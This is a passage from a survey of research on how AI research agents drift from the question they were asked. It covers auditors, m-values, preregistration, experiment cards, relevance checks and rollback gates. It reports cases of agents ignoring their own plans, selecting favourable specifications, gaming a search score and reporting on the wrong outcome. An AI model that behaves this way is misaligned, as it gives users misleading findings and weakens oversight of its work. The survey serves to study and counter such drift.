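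The team also tested checks between gathering evidence and making a decision. These lowered average drift by 0.16 from roughly 1.6, and agreement with later developments rose slightly. Qwen3-235B both wrote the answers and scored their drift, so the scores may reflect that model's blind spots. Three human raters agreed closely on how persuasive a set of answers was, with 98.5% of paired ratings within one point on a seven-point scale, but this doesn't show whether people would agree on drift.

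In *Where Do Deep-Research Agents Go Wrong?*, Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026; not the team that recommended monitors) looked for the exact places where a search fails. They divided 2,790 trajectories into spans, each a stretch of work towards one local aim. Two language models proposed possible errors, and two experts from a pool of seven checked the proposals against the full trajectory. A span counted as an error only if it introduced or relied on a mistaken or unsupported judgement that affected the answer. Failed searches and tentative guesses did not count.

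Errors appeared in 97.3% of the runs that gave a wrong final answer and in 36.9% of those that gave the right one. The experts marked 2.9% of retrieval spans as errors, compared with 60.5% of the spans in which the agent chose between candidates or settled on an answer. Query drift and word provenance are measured only on the searches, so they may miss the steps where errors are more common.

The team built an automated auditor that lists the agent's claims, checks the support for each, and traces which later steps rely on them. On a benchmark of 1,000 trajectories, its F1 score against the experts' labels was 48% to 55%, depending on the model that ran it. F1 is high only if the auditor finds most errors and raises few false alarms. The same or similar models scored 22% to 34% when they just read the trajectory. The auditor found the earliest error in only 20% to 24% of cases.

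One trajectory shows why the earliest error is hard to find. The agent had to identify a snooker match from clues about both players. It settled early on the 2021 UK Championship final, then used the year the winner turned professional to satisfy a clue about the loser. Most of the simpler auditing methods detected that contradiction but missed the premature choice of match that led to it.

"Goal drift" is only one of the 18 types of fault in this study, so the overall scores don't show how well the auditor detects a change of question. The auditor's focus on whether claims are supported could be a weakness here. The data supported the tutoring agent's claim that tutored girls missed fewer days, so an auditor would have to notice that the claim was about the wrong outcome.

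### Position among possible analyses

When an agent analyses data, an evaluator can also ask how unusual its result is among those it might have reported. For this purpose Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, short for "multiverse value". A p-value concerns what one analysis would give on other data sets, whereas the m-value concerns what other analyses would give on the same data. Let Π be a probability distribution over analyses free of major methodological errors, and let T be the result of an analysis drawn from it. For a reported result t₀,

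m = 2 × min{Pr(T ≤ t₀), Pr(T ≥ t₀)}.

To estimate the m-value in practice, one runs K analyses, counts how many results are at least as high as the reported one and how many are no higher, and doubles the smaller fraction. Suppose ten specifications estimate the effect of tutoring on test scores, in marks, as −1.1, −0.6, −0.4, −0.2, 0.0, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 and 2.0. If the agent reports 0.9, two of the ten results are at least that high and nine are no higher, so m = 2 × 2/10 = 0.4. If it reports 2.0, m = 2 × 1/10 = 0.2. The lowest m-value a result in the list can have is 2/K, so reaching 0.05 takes at least 40 analyses. The estimate is also rough with ten independent analyses, where an m-value of 0.2 has a standard error of about 0.19.

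Few human teams could write enough analyses to make this useful, so Miao and colleagues use agents, in a procedure they call Agentic Bootstrap. They give the agents opposing or neutral personas, log every specification the agents fit, including those the agents would never have reported, and keep the ones that pass review. This procedure produced the persona experiment's pool of 4,392 immigration specifications for about $100.

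Forty-two human teams had reported 897 specifications on the same question. If their results had been random draws from the agents' pool, 5% would have had an m-value below 0.05, but 13.5% did. Among statistically significant results, 40% of the teams' had an m-value below 0.05, compared with 16.7% of the agents'. One team's estimate was more than 12 standard errors below zero, so its p-value was minuscule, but its m-value was 0.03.

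Miao and colleagues consider this excess consistent with substantial selective reporting by the human teams. It could also arise if people and agents analyse data differently. About 20% of the human specifications used a type of statistical model that the agents never tried, and the results of those specifications could fall at the edge of the agents' distribution even if the teams had not reported selectively.

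The m-value depends on the choice of Π. Suppose someone adds ten more analyses to the tutoring list, all by pro-tutoring agents, and five of these analyses give at least 2.0 marks. The m-value of the 2.0 result rises from 0.2 to 0.6, although neither the result nor the data has changed. Miao and colleagues gave their three personas equal numbers of runs, which is reasonable but arbitrary. Someone has to fix the list before the m-value can be interpreted, as with the candidate pool for a literature search.

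They tested one source of this dependence by rebuilding the pool with OpenAI's Codex instead of Claude Code. The two sets of m-values ranked the human results in much the same order (a correlation of 0.93) and agreed on 93% of the classifications at the 0.05 threshold. But a pool that put no result below 0.05 would have agreed with the original on 86.5%, so the rank correlation is better evidence that the choice of agent matters little here. Using different personas might matter more.

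A low m-value is a reason to check a result more closely, but the result may still be right. If only one of 100 specifications deals properly with pupils who missed the second test, the best estimate could easily be the most unusual. Conversely, if most agents make the same mistake, the mistake will look typical.

The m-value is also better suited to the statistical fault in the tutoring report than to the change of question. Before building the pool, someone has to decide which analyses address the question. If the pool included analyses of attendance, the agent's finding about girls might look ordinary. Miao and colleagues compared the human results by z-statistic, which has no units, so a result in days could be compared with a result in marks without anyone noticing that they answer different questions.

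### What a sound measure needs

To tell drift from a sensible revision, an evaluator needs a record of what the person wanted to know. The typed question seldom has enough detail. The district would have to state which test and which pupils it meant, and whether it wanted to know about the average pupil or about any pupil. People may not know all this at the start. The junior researchers added details only after they had read an answer, and some of those additions may have been changes of mind. Each entry in the record should be dated so that nobody mistakes a later request for part of the original question.

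The evaluator also needs the full log, including abandoned analyses and searches. Outsiders often cannot get this log. Wen and colleagues left out closed commercial systems because those systems do not reveal their intermediate steps.

Someone must then judge whether each change was warranted, given what the agent knew at the time. The judge should preferably not know the outcome of the change, because a striking result can make a poor decision look wise. At least two people should judge a sample independently, so that readers can see how often the judges agree.

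Marking errors by hand took each of the seven experts who did it for Wang and colleagues over 300 hours, or at least 45 minutes of expert time per trajectory in total. Developers could use less laborious measures to decide which steps a person reads, but these would often miss a swap as close in wording as attendance for test scores. Developers would also need people to read a random sample of the steps that weren't flagged, to estimate how much drift these measures miss.

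## Fixing the question and plan in advance

A dated record of what the district wanted would help an evaluator find drift after a run, and it can also constrain the agent during the run. The table lists five anchoring defenses that use such a record, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Defense | For the tutoring agent | Freedom it removes | Freedom it leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restating the question in the prompt | The district's question reappears every few steps | Losing the question as the context fills up | What the question means, and every choice of analysis |
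| Fixing the estimand | Average difference in end-of-year mathematics marks, over all pupils | Swapping the outcome or the group | Missing marks, control variables, statistical model |
| Locking the analysis plan | Analysis code frozen before the agent opens the scores | Picking a specification by its result | Anything tried before the lock, and cases the plan does not cover |
| Keeping an unchangeable record of each prediction | "Girls will gain at least two marks", logged before that test | Rewriting a prediction to fit the result | Which predictions to test, and how demanding to make them |
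| Registering with an outside party before the data exist | Plan filed before the pupils sit the test | Backdating the plan, or trying it out in secret | Filing many plans, or asking a poor question |

### Reminders and definitions

A reminder helps when the agent has lost an instruction, as happened in Kirgis and colleagues' study, probably when the agents condensed their histories. In Arike and colleagues' trading simulation, stating the goal more emphatically reduced drift in every model. The effect looks smaller on research tasks. In the *Lazy Grounding* experiments, telling the agent to keep the question fixed only partly stopped it from answering a related one.

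Restating a vague question also leaves it vague. If the district asks whether tutoring "works", an agent that keeps rereading the question can still report on attendance. Fixing the estimand makes the question specific by naming the outcome, the pupils and the comparison. The district could ask for the average difference in end-of-year mathematics marks between pupils offered tutoring and pupils not offered it, among everyone enrolled in September. The word "offered" means that pupils who dropped out of the programme still count in the tutoring group. Defining a term can also prevent agents from interpreting it differently. Gao and Xiao's agents split over "volume" but not over the quoted spread, which their instructions defined.

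Fixing the estimand does little to solve the statistical problem, because the agent can still choose its exclusions, controls and model. In Miao and colleagues' study, those choices were enough for opposing personas to still produce different results.

### Locks on the analysis plan

To remove those choices as well, a developer can have the agent write its analysis code before it sees any outcomes and then freeze the code. The usual tool is a hash, a short fingerprint computed from a file that changes if even one character of the file is altered. A plan that isn't locked this way may do little to constrain an agent. Experiments by Alizadeh and colleagues suggest this, because Claude Code disregarded its own plans in them.

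Researchers who study AI systems have started to lock their own experiments in this way. *SlowLab* (2026), a benchmark in which agents run a simulated year of irreversible experiments, froze its sample size, tests, prompts and code. The software would start the run only if the hashes of 167 files matched. The lock did not cover the preregistration documents, whose hashes were recorded afterwards.

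In two other studies, researchers made a decision about the analysis while they knew some of the results, which locking a plan is supposed to prevent. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) froze and hashed its plan before the formal run but did not deposit it in a public registry. The researchers also ran the analysis program once as a test before freezing it, and so saw estimates for three of the configurations under study. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026), which evaluates an agent that chooses its own topics, amended its plan after the researchers had seen the results of three runs, so that an earlier pilot would count as the first run. Both papers disclosed this, so readers can allow for it.

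### Experiment cards

A single locked plan suits a single test, but an agent that runs dozens of experiments, each building on the last, needs a system that can record a new prediction for each one. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*. They used it to study which training choices help a simulated four-legged robot cross rooms full of obstacles when those rooms differ from the ones it trained in. The robot's navigation policy, the program that decides where it walks, trained in rooms with one density of obstacles. The agents then scored it in rooms with a quarter to four times that density, using a weighted success rate out of 100 that counted crowded rooms more heavily.

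Their earlier system was a loop that read a problem statement, then proposed, ran and evaluated experiments on its own. They report that it drifted towards small refinements of the best configuration so far. In the new system, every experiment has a card with a fixed format. Before training starts, an agent writes on it why the experiment is worth running, what the agent expects to happen, and what result would count against that prediction (the falsification clause). These entries cannot be changed once the experiment runs. Afterwards, agents add the score, an analysis that separates findings from interpretation, and the next open question.

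The work ran in eleven parallel streams. Five streams each studied one established training method, and the other six combined methods, looked for new ones or tuned existing ones. Zhang and colleagues ran the whole system twice. In one arm, agents consulted a program called kkanbu when they chose a direction. It held 54 statements about what one researcher considers good science, drawn mostly from interviews. In the other arm, agents chose without it.

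The agents in both arms recorded most of their predictions as false, in 20 of 27 completed experiments with kkanbu and 19 of 27 without it. In one case without kkanbu, a change to the robot's training reward raised the score by 2.6 points, but the agents recorded the prediction as false because the card had required 3.

The best trained policy also came from the arm without kkanbu. An agent first trained the policy to respond consistently when obstacle density changed, but this only made it less sensitive to obstacles. A second attempt, with a larger network and a stronger incentive, also failed. The analysis then traced the problem to the demonstrations the policy was copying. The planner that produced them had never stepped sideways in about 8.65 million frames. With new demonstrations that included sidestepping and braking, the same kind of policy scored 91, compared with a baseline of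 79. A loop that kept only improvements would have discarded the first two experiments and the clue they contained.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that structure alone prevents drift, but their experiment cannot show this because it compares a system with kkanbu to one without it, and both used the cards. The evidence for the cards is an informal contrast with the earlier loop, and other features might also have helped. For example, all agents in both arms were told that tuning which teaches nothing beyond a higher score is not a genuine experiment. Isolating the effect of the cards would require running the system with and without them under the same instructions. Even the comparison between the two arms is uncertain, because a different researcher operated each one.

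The share of falsified predictions is good evidence that the agents did not rewrite predictions to fit results. It is weaker evidence about drift, because an agent can honestly record failed predictions while testing one trivial adjustment after another. The share also depends on how demanding the agents made their predictions.

Cards leave some room for selection within an experiment. One prediction survived its test with a gain of about 5 points, but the agents had used scores from the evaluation rooms to choose which saved version of the policy to report. An audit attributed about 1.9 of those points to that choice.

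### A log of changing hypotheses

*Toward Auditable AI Scientists* (Takahara and Mizoguchi, 2026) describes a related system, the Hypothesis Evolution Protocol (HEP). The agent enters each hypothesis in a registry with the probability that it is true and an observation that would test it. It can change that probability only by attaching evidence. It may declare a hypothesis supported once the probability reaches 0.8 and refuted once it falls to 0.2, and it can shelve the rest with a stated reason. The agent must have evidence on the original hypotheses before it can refine or merge them. Each log entry includes a hash of the previous one, so altering an old entry breaks the chain of hashes.

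HEP lets an agent abandon its first hypothesis, as long as the log records how it got to the next. An agent studying how atoms arrange themselves in a family of crystals gave one electronic explanation a probability of 0.50, which fell to 0.14 after its tests. A refined version fell from 0.58 to 0.18, and the agent turned to a different part of the crystal. In the tutoring case, a similar log would contain a hypothesis about scores, a verdict on it, and then a new hypothesis about girls' attendance, so a reader could see the switch even if the report did not mention it.

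Takahara and Mizoguchi ran HEP and an ordinary planning agent three times each on the same model, GPT-5.5. The planning agent spent 83% of its classified steps on tests and none on revising beliefs, whereas the HEP agent regularly revised a belief after evidence. This difference is partly due to the setup, because only the HEP agent had a tool for recording beliefs. The comparison shows that the model will use the tool, but not whether its conclusions are any better.

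The tests also appear to have been lenient. Every hypothesis that started above 0.7 ended up supported. Either the agent judged well or it did not test its favoured hypotheses severely, and Takahara and Mizoguchi acknowledge both possibilities. Merged hypotheses started at 0.81 on average, already past the threshold for support. The agent also certifies its own evidence as trustworthy. In one run with an older model, GPT-4.1, the agent proposed three hypotheses and carried out calculations but never attached a result to any of the hypotheses.

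*Making AI Scientists Auditable from Evidence to Claim* (2026) provides evidence that good records make research easier to check, but less evidence that they prevent drift. When auditors checked the claims, its system, XCIENTIST, did better than each rival in all nine comparisons, mostly because fewer of its claims were impossible to verify. Rates of what the paper calls confirmed drift varied across systems and settings.

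### Registration before the data exist

Someone who controls an entire log can rewrite it and recompute every hash. An outside registry prevents this by holding its own dated copy. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* proposes requiring AI scientists to submit each hypothesis to a shared, machine-readable repository before any simulation or automated laboratory test. The research software could submit hypotheses automatically, so skipping this step would have to be deliberate. The repository would also preserve failed hypotheses, which journals rarely publish and which could help train later systems. The paper concedes that it would be hard to get people to agree on a central repository and comply with it.

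A date shows when the agent filed its plan, but not what it had already tried. A clinical trial takes too long and costs too much for anyone to run it secretly before registering it. But an agent can analyse the district's file several ways in minutes, then register the analysis that gave the best result. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, offers a template for studies that use AI agents as experimental subjects. Researchers using it report how many prompts and models they tried beforehand and attest that data collection has not begun. Vaccaro admits that researchers can lie, but argues that a false statement on record makes deception riskier.

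*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) describes a protocol that removes the opportunity in studies where a language model produces the measurements. Suppose the tutoring agent has a model grade pupils' essays and rewords the grading prompt until the tutored pupils score higher. Under the protocol, the agent can refine its method freely on current models. It then registers the exact prompt, settings and analysis, along with a rule for which future models are eligible, and runs the study on the first eligible model released afterwards. The agent cannot have secretly tried the study on that model before registering, because the model was not yet available.

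Thomas and colleagues tested the protocol on two tasks where they knew the right answer. In one, models judged whether 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so the true share should be zero, and a result of 3% or more counted as a hack. In the other, models chose the day with fewer calories in each of 100 pairs of food diaries. The later day had fewer calories in about half the pairs, and a result of 53% or more counted as a hack. The researchers tried 11 configurations, which varied the wording, examples, randomness and number of items per prompt, on 20 models from four companies. Whenever a configuration hacked one model, they checked whether it also hacked the next one released.

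Hacks carried over in about a quarter of cases on each task (6 of 23 on the reviews and 12 of 44 on the diaries). The team also preregistered its own experiment in March 2026. Of the seven configurations that had hacked the last model before that date, one hacked the first eligible model after it, Grok 4.20.

The low bar for a hack makes the diary result look better than it is. A fair coin tossed 100 times would pass it, with at least 53 heads, in 31% of trials. In the diary results, 44 of the 184 usable combinations of model and configuration (24%) passed. Configurations that had just succeeded did so again on the next model 27% of the time, which is barely more often. Most of these hacks were therefore probably luck, and almost any fresh measurement would have removed them. Thomas and colleagues chose the bar to be sensitive, and note that a conventional significance test would require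 59%. On the reviews, only 12% of combinations passed but 26% of hacks succeeded again on the next model, so some of those configurations probably had a lasting bias.

Still, removing lucky results is much of what preregistration is for, and the protocol does this with little loss of sensitivity and a short delay. When Thomas and colleagues added real effects to the diary data, the next model detected them again about as often as the same model did in a second measurement. The median wait for a new model was about ten days. Waiting without committing to a plan would not have been enough, because four of the six models released after the preregistration could still be hacked by at least one configuration.

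An agent could get around the protocol by registering many plans privately and reporting only the one that works. If each hack independently has a one in four chance of carrying over, there is a 68% chance that at least one of four will. Registries discourage such multiple registrations by flagging near-duplicates or eventually making every plan public. The protocol also cannot prevent a company from running a study on its own unreleased model.

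More importantly, a new model does not supply new data about the pupils. If the agent reached its result by dropping certain pupils from a file of existing marks, the next model would run the same code and get the same answer. For that kind of study, the district could hold back the marks until the agent has registered its plan.

### Preregistration as a mark of quality

As agents write more papers, journals and conferences may want software to screen them, and preregistration is easy to check for. Hullman (2026), in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, objects to ranking or rejecting papers because they lack a preregistration. She accepts automated checks for fake citations or results that the authors' own code cannot reproduce. She also grants that preregistration helps readers tell predictions from later explanations, and that AI could help enforce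 it. In one analysis she cites, only 14% of 201 articles had a review that mentioned opening the preregistration.

Hullman calls this statistically incoherent because, as Devezer and colleagues argue, a test chosen after seeing the data can still be valid with the right correction. A researcher can also present the finding as exploratory. A rule that favours preregistered work would therefore penalize valid research and push researchers towards questions that are easy to formalize in advance.

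Her argument about incentives is the most relevant to drift. She argues that when reviewers reward what they can measure, researchers put less effort into what reviewers can't measure, such as identifying the right estimand. An agent trained to pass this kind of review could preregister a question about attendance, follow its plan perfectly, and never answer the district's question.

Vaccaro's paper gives the best reply, which is that preregistration allows exploration and forbids only presenting it as a planned test. Researchers can also preregister a whole set of specifications instead of one. Preregistration is more useful when experiments are cheap, because cost no longer limits how many a researcher can try. To show how much a researcher's choices can change a result, Vaccaro tested whether language models share a human bias in estimating numbers, using 2,430 combinations of model, prompt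 and other choices. The results ranged from a strong bias in the human direction to a strong bias in the opposite direction. If a researcher reported only one combination, published code would let others repeat it but would not show how many more the researcher had tried.

This is a better answer to the charge that preregistration stifles discovery than to Hullman's main point. She is right that a valid correction can replace a preregistered plan, but the correction has to reflect the search that took place, which readers of an agent's paper seldom know. A developer could estimate the error rate by running the agent on shuffled data, but the estimate would apply only to that agent with those instructions, so someone would still have to fix the agent and its instructions in advance. Preregistration therefore helps readers decide how far to trust a stated error rate, but it is a poor basis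 for judging whether the question was worth asking.

### The cost of a locked plan

Fixing a plan in advance does not correct flaws in its design. Ding and colleagues point out that published code and results do not show whether an experiment could have proved its hypothesis wrong. For example, an agent might change its method, data set and settings all at once and credit any improvement to the method. Even if it had registered that design beforehand, the comparison would not show whether the method caused the improvement.

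The initial question may be wrong. Most of the initial questions that Wen and colleagues collected were incomplete, so an agent that fixed the first version would have committed to a question the user did not quite mean. The agent would do better to first ask the user about the outcome and the group, and to check which pupils have marks without looking at the marks themselves.

Plans can also be too rigid about results. The 2.6-point gain that missed its 3-point bar may well have been a real improvement. Recording the prediction as false did little harm, because the card kept the number and a later experiment could follow it up. A rule that required the agents to delete the change would have been worse. Vaccaro accepts that researchers who follow a plan strictly will sometimes have to report an analysis they now think is inferior. Her template allows changes that researchers can foresee,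 such as switching to harder items if a pilot shows that the first set was too easy, provided they write the rule beforehand.

Fixing the estimand in advance is easy for a district that knows what it wants, and it would have prevented the tutoring report's switch to attendance. Locking every step of the analysis is harder, because real data files contain surprises, and it mainly helps control the error rate. It is therefore most worthwhile for the final test that the district will act on. The robot researchers could not have fixed an estimand at the outset, because they did not yet know that the demonstrations were the problem. For a question that open, an agent can commit to one prediction at a time, but a separate check is needed on whether the next prediction still serves the original question.

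## Checks that let the plan change

An agent can tie each new prediction to the original question by having a language model review every test before it runs. POPPER, the agent that multiplies e-values across its experiments, does this. Other systems let the agent revise its methods against a fixed score, withdraw conclusions, or show readers the analyses it did not choose.

### A relevance check on every test

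POPPER tries to refute a null hypothesis through a series of narrower tests. One agent proposes a test with its own null and alternative hypotheses. It receives the main hypothesis, the earlier tests and their p-values, and the names of the tables and columns, but has no access to the data itself. A relevance checker, also a language model, scores from 0 to 1 how strongly the main null implies the null of the proposed test. POPPER discards proposals that score too low, and another agent writes and runs the code for the rest. POPPER converts each p-value to an e-value and multiplies it into a running product. It stops when the product reaches 1/α or it has used up its allotted tests.

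In one run by Huang and colleagues, the hypothesis was that the gene ZAP70 regulates interleukin-2, an immune signalling protein. With α = 0.1, the product had to reach 10. A test of physical interactions between proteins gave p = 1 and cut the product to 0.5. A test for correlated activity between the gene and related genes across tissues raised it to 2.67, and a later test of rare mutations raised it above 30.

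To measure false positives, the researchers shuffled the columns of each data set so that no real relationships remained. They also ran POPPER without the relevance checker. Power is the share of true hypotheses that the system confirmed.

| Data | False positives with the checker | False positives without it | Power with the checker | Power without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published findings from six fields | 10.3% | 13.4% | 63.8% | 61.0% |
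| Genes and interleukin-2 | 8.2% | 34.0% | 58.0% | 89.7% |
| Genes and interferon-gamma | 8.5% | 30.0% | 59.1% | 71.7% |

The higher power without the checker is not an advantage, because a system that accepts a third of false hypotheses will also accept more true ones.

Both versions used the same e-values, so the statistics alone did not keep the error rate near 10%. Only the relevance check would stop POPPER from counting a valid test of girls' attendance as evidence that tutoring raises scores. The checker compares each proposal with the main hypothesis, not with the previous test, which should make it harder for the agent to drift from that hypothesis in small steps.

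The checker is somewhat lenient. It rated 85% of a sample of 90 proposals as strongly implied by the main hypothesis, whereas three of the researchers gave that rating to 77%. Among 128 failed runs, 17% included a test of something the main hypothesis did not imply, and 36% included a misread p-value. These results come from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With the weaker Claude 3.5 Haiku, the false-positive rate on the interleukin-2 data was 78%.

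Newer models probably judge relevance better, but they also have to choose valid tests, because an e-value calculated from an invalid p-value is itself invalid, even if the test is relevant. *Fisher-R1* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 425 hypothesis-testing tasks, gives an example in which GPT-5.4 noticed outliers in the data, fitted a linear regression anyway, and reported a false discovery.

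### Fixing each analysis just before its data arrive

An agent can also revise its analysis during a single experiment if the data arrive in batches. *Recursively Self-Improving LLM Agents with Causality-Driven Exploration* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a rule called Lock Before Reveal, which requires the agent to fix its analysis of each batch before it sees that batch's outcomes. Those outcomes then count towards the final estimate, and the agent can use them to improve its analysis of later batches. If the experimenter assigned the treatment at random with known probabilities, the estimate is unbiased however the agent searches for improvements.

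The researchers gave eleven language models 240 experiments each. Every experiment used real records and a randomly assigned treatment that had no effect. The models spent ten rounds looking for better control variables. When they could reuse all the outcomes in every round, 11.1% of their results were false positives, compared with a nominal rate of 5%. Under the rule, the rate was 6.8%. The models' first analyses, chosen before they saw any outcomes, had a false positive rate of 7.5%, so the remaining excess did not come from the search.

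The protection came from the timing. When He and colleagues took the analyses proposed under the rule, reran them on the complete data and reported the most significant one, the rate rose again, to 8.8–12.1% depending on the model. The usual alternative is to reserve some data for the search. In experiments with a real effect, reserving three of ten batches made the confidence intervals 2–7% wider than they were with no control variables, while the rule made them 13–17% narrower.

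The agent could change only how it adjusted for differences between people. If the tutoring agent analysed test scores in one school and attendance in the next, each result could be valid, but their average would be meaningless.

### A locked score and a later sample

In *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics*, a Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia working paper, Shin (2026) gave an agent much more freedom over its method. The agent could rewrite one script freely, but it could not change the data, the sample or the program that scored the script. A log listed every attempt. Only after the search ended did Shin assemble later data and score the winning script on it once.

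The task was to combine 23 professional forecasts of economic growth in the euro area into one. A simple average is known to be hard to beat. An earlier method drops some forecasters and moves the weights of the rest closer to equal, but nobody had a good rule for choosing its two settings in real time. The written instructions were to find such a rule and not to combine the method with others. Three runs of Claude Code, using Claude Opus 4.6, made 661 attempts and kept each change that reduced the error. The errors below are relative to the simple average, so a value under 1 is an improvement.

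| Run | Method at the end of the search | Error on the search sample | Error on 2017–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Picks forecasters that are selected consistently and weights them by recent accuracy | 0.858 | 0.945 |
| 2 | Ranks forecasters and corrects for their latest error | 0.510 | 0.811 |
| 3 | Tunes a variant of the original method and blends it with another | 0.808 | 1.089 |

The discoveries of Runs 1 and 2 held up outside the search sample, though with much smaller gains, but Run 3's did not. An earlier version from Run 3, without the blend, had an error of 1.005 on the later data, so adding the blend improved the search score but made the later forecasts worse. With only 36 later quarters, none of this is certain. Even Run 2's advantage had a p-value of 0.13, and Run 3 slightly beat the simple average when Shin rebuilt the data from current sources. The model may also have learned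 some of the later growth figures in training.

The two successful runs both abandoned the original question. Shin had asked how to tune one particular method, but the runs found good ways to combine forecasts instead. The versions that stayed closest to that method had errors between 1.00 and 1.03 on the later data, no better than the simple average. A report on Run 2's success alone would omit this discouraging answer to the original question.

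The instructions contributed to the drift because they also told the agent to combine near-misses or try something radical if it ran out of ideas. Software can enforce a rule about which file the agent edits, but enforcing a rule against combining methods requires interpreting the code. Shin could still see from the log when each run left the assigned method and what it tried instead.

Forecasting also suits this arrangement unusually well because the true growth figure eventually becomes known. The district will never learn the true effect of tutoring, so an agent's estimate of it can't be scored the same way. Shin warns that if the scoring program rewarded a low p-value instead, the loop would automate p-hacking.

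### Conclusions that the agent can withdraw

A deep research agent usually has no score to improve, but it can delay its conclusions and withdraw them if the evidence changes. *DEEPREWIND* (Abaskohi, Dabiriaghdam and colleagues, 2026) added such controls to Open Deep Research, a public agent. The system keeps a graph of sources, evidence, claims, hypotheses, plans and passages of the draft, with links that record which items support, contradict or depend on others. When the agent accepts a conclusion, the system adds it to the graph as a commitment.

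Before that happens, GPT-4o predicts how the commitment would change the graph. The system considers how far the commitment would narrow the rival hypotheses (κ), how much contrary evidence it would suppress (λ), how costly it would be to undo (γ), and how likely later research is to expose a contradiction (TC). Each is a number from 0 to 1, and

risk = (κ + λ + γ)/3 × (1 − TC).

The system blocks the commitment if the risk is above 0.35 or if the evidence on the claim is closely divided. Suppose the tutoring agent has read a strong favourable report and a weaker critical one, and κ = 1, λ = 0.3, γ = 0.95 and TC = 0.5. The risk is 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375, so the agent must keep looking. If it has read only favourable pages, λ is 0 by the paper's formula, and the risk can't exceed 0.67 × 0.5 = 0.33, which is below the threshold. The gate is therefore weakest when the search has been entirely one-sided,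 unless the model predicts that later research is unlikely to expose a contradiction. Abaskohi and colleagues found failures in which a conclusion passed too early on reliable but incomplete evidence.

After committing to a claim, the system checks for strong contrary evidence. If its belief in the claim falls below 0.5, the system retracts the commitment and marks the plans and draft passages that depended on it as out of date, but keeps findings with independent support.

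To test the system, the researchers planted invented evidence before the search began and measured the share of runs that did not adopt the planted position unless they found independent support for it on the web. That share rose from 44% to 72% when the planted evidence supported the claim being investigated, from 38% to 76% when it contradicted the claim, and from 61% to 83% when it was merely distracting.

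The headline result is a 59.1% fall in premature commitments, which are accepted conclusions overturned by evidence found later in the same run. Their share fell from 31.7% to 13.1% in ordinary runs, from 24.0% to 8.5% when the agent started from the most plausible of five rival beliefs, and from 46.4% to 20.2% when it started from the least plausible. The 59.1% figure matches the average over these three settings, all of which ran the agent on GPT-4o. Most of the reduction came from the gate, since the share in ordinary runs was only 14.5% without rollback. The measure can miss premature commitments, because an agent that stops searching after it reaches a conclusion will find nothing to overturn it.

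The reports improved more modestly, with the share of reference findings they contained rising by an average of 3.6 percentage points across four models, including GPT-5.4. The controls added about 14% to the running time. Nobody has checked whether GPT-4o's predictions about the graph are accurate, and the researchers tried only a few settings and kept the best, which may inflate the results.

Rollback also has limits outside the graph. El Hamraoui, Jose and colleagues (2026), in *A Graph-Based Reinforcement Learning Framework for Structured Drift Diagnosis and Recovery*, note that resetting an agent's message history does not undo what it has already done to other systems. Even if the agent has only read pages, a misleading one stays online, and the agent may find it again. Similarly, if the tutoring agent looks at the reserved marks, dislikes the result and rolls back, its next test on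 those marks no longer uses unseen data.

### Showing the other analyses

A developer can leave the agent's choices unrestricted and show readers how much they affect the results. A multiverse report gives the estimate from every defensible specification. The estimates are often sorted from lowest to highest, above a grid showing the choices behind each one. The m-value summarizes these estimates in one number. Bertran and colleagues recommend that every AI-generated analysis come with a multiverse report and the exact prompts.

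Some evidence suggests that this helps readers. In *Agentic Path Maps*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Reif and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 people with moderate knowledge of statistics and asked what they believed about two questions, such as whether having children affects the rate of extramarital affairs. For one question, each participant saw a single analysis, always the one with the highest or lowest result of nine. For the other, they saw three analyses or all nine. The researchers measured how far participants moved from their earlier belief towards an extreme result, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Seeing several analyses reduced this movement by 0.28.

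Participants also took over two minutes longer and found the task more demanding. Nine analyses seemed to help slightly more than three, but the study was too small to establish this. When participants saw only one analysis, few thought of specific alternatives. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues treated the median of the nine as the sensible result, although it could be wrong. The alternatives also came from expert analysts, so the study does not show how people respond to alternatives generated by an agent.

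*ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) starts from finished analyses instead of a list of choices. It uses language models to extract each decision from the code, group equivalent decisions, and identify which ones are alternatives to each other. It found 317 forks in 204 agent analyses and 19 human analyses of the red-card data, but only 17 were both common and seriously contested. The method used to calculate standard errors had the strongest association with whether an agent declared the hypothesis supported.

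Reading the code matters because written reports leave out many of the decisions made in it. Balaji and colleagues could recover only about 64% of the decisions in the agents' code from the agents' reports, and about 53% for the human teams. A list of categories that other researchers had prepared for the same analyses did not cover 60% of the most common decisions.

The exact count of forks is unreliable, since repeated runs on identical input gave between 281 and 317. However, all 40 forks that more than ten analyses had reached reappeared in a second, independent build. The viewer shows which forks matter most but hides the direction in which each option moves the result, so that users cannot easily choose options to get the answer they want. Balaji and colleagues have not yet tested the viewer with users.

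A multiverse report can hide a change of question, as can the pool of analyses behind an m-value. *Towards a Geometric Characterization of Multiverse Analysis* (2026) therefore requires every specification to estimate the same quantity, or at least comparable quantities.

### The checks applied to the tutoring question

| Check | What it would catch | What it would miss | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
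| Sequential tests with a relevance check | Attendance counted as evidence about scores | A main hypothesis that was already wrong, or an irrelevant test that the checker passes | New data for each test and a precise null |
| Analysis locked before each batch | Control variables chosen for their effect on the result | A change of outcome, unless the estimand is also fixed | Random assignment and marks that arrive in batches |
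| Held-back pupils, used once | A chance finding about girls' attendance | A real effect on attendance reported in place of scores | Pupils whose data the agent has never seen, and someone to guard them |
| Gate and rollback | A conclusion accepted from early pages despite contrary evidence | A well-supported answer to the wrong question | A complete record of the search and time for more reading |
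| Multiverse report | A favourable estimate that most other analyses contradict | Analyses missing from the set | The code for every analysis and a reader's time |

Most of these checks address the statistical fault or weak evidence. Of the checks in the table, only the relevance check is designed to compare each new step with the question, and it relies on a model's judgement.

If the marks already exist, the district could withhold half the pupils' records from the agent and have a person run the one agreed test of scores on them. That person would also need to compare the outcome in the final report with the one the district asked about. This comparison takes minutes for one report, whereas reading the full log of a long run could take days.

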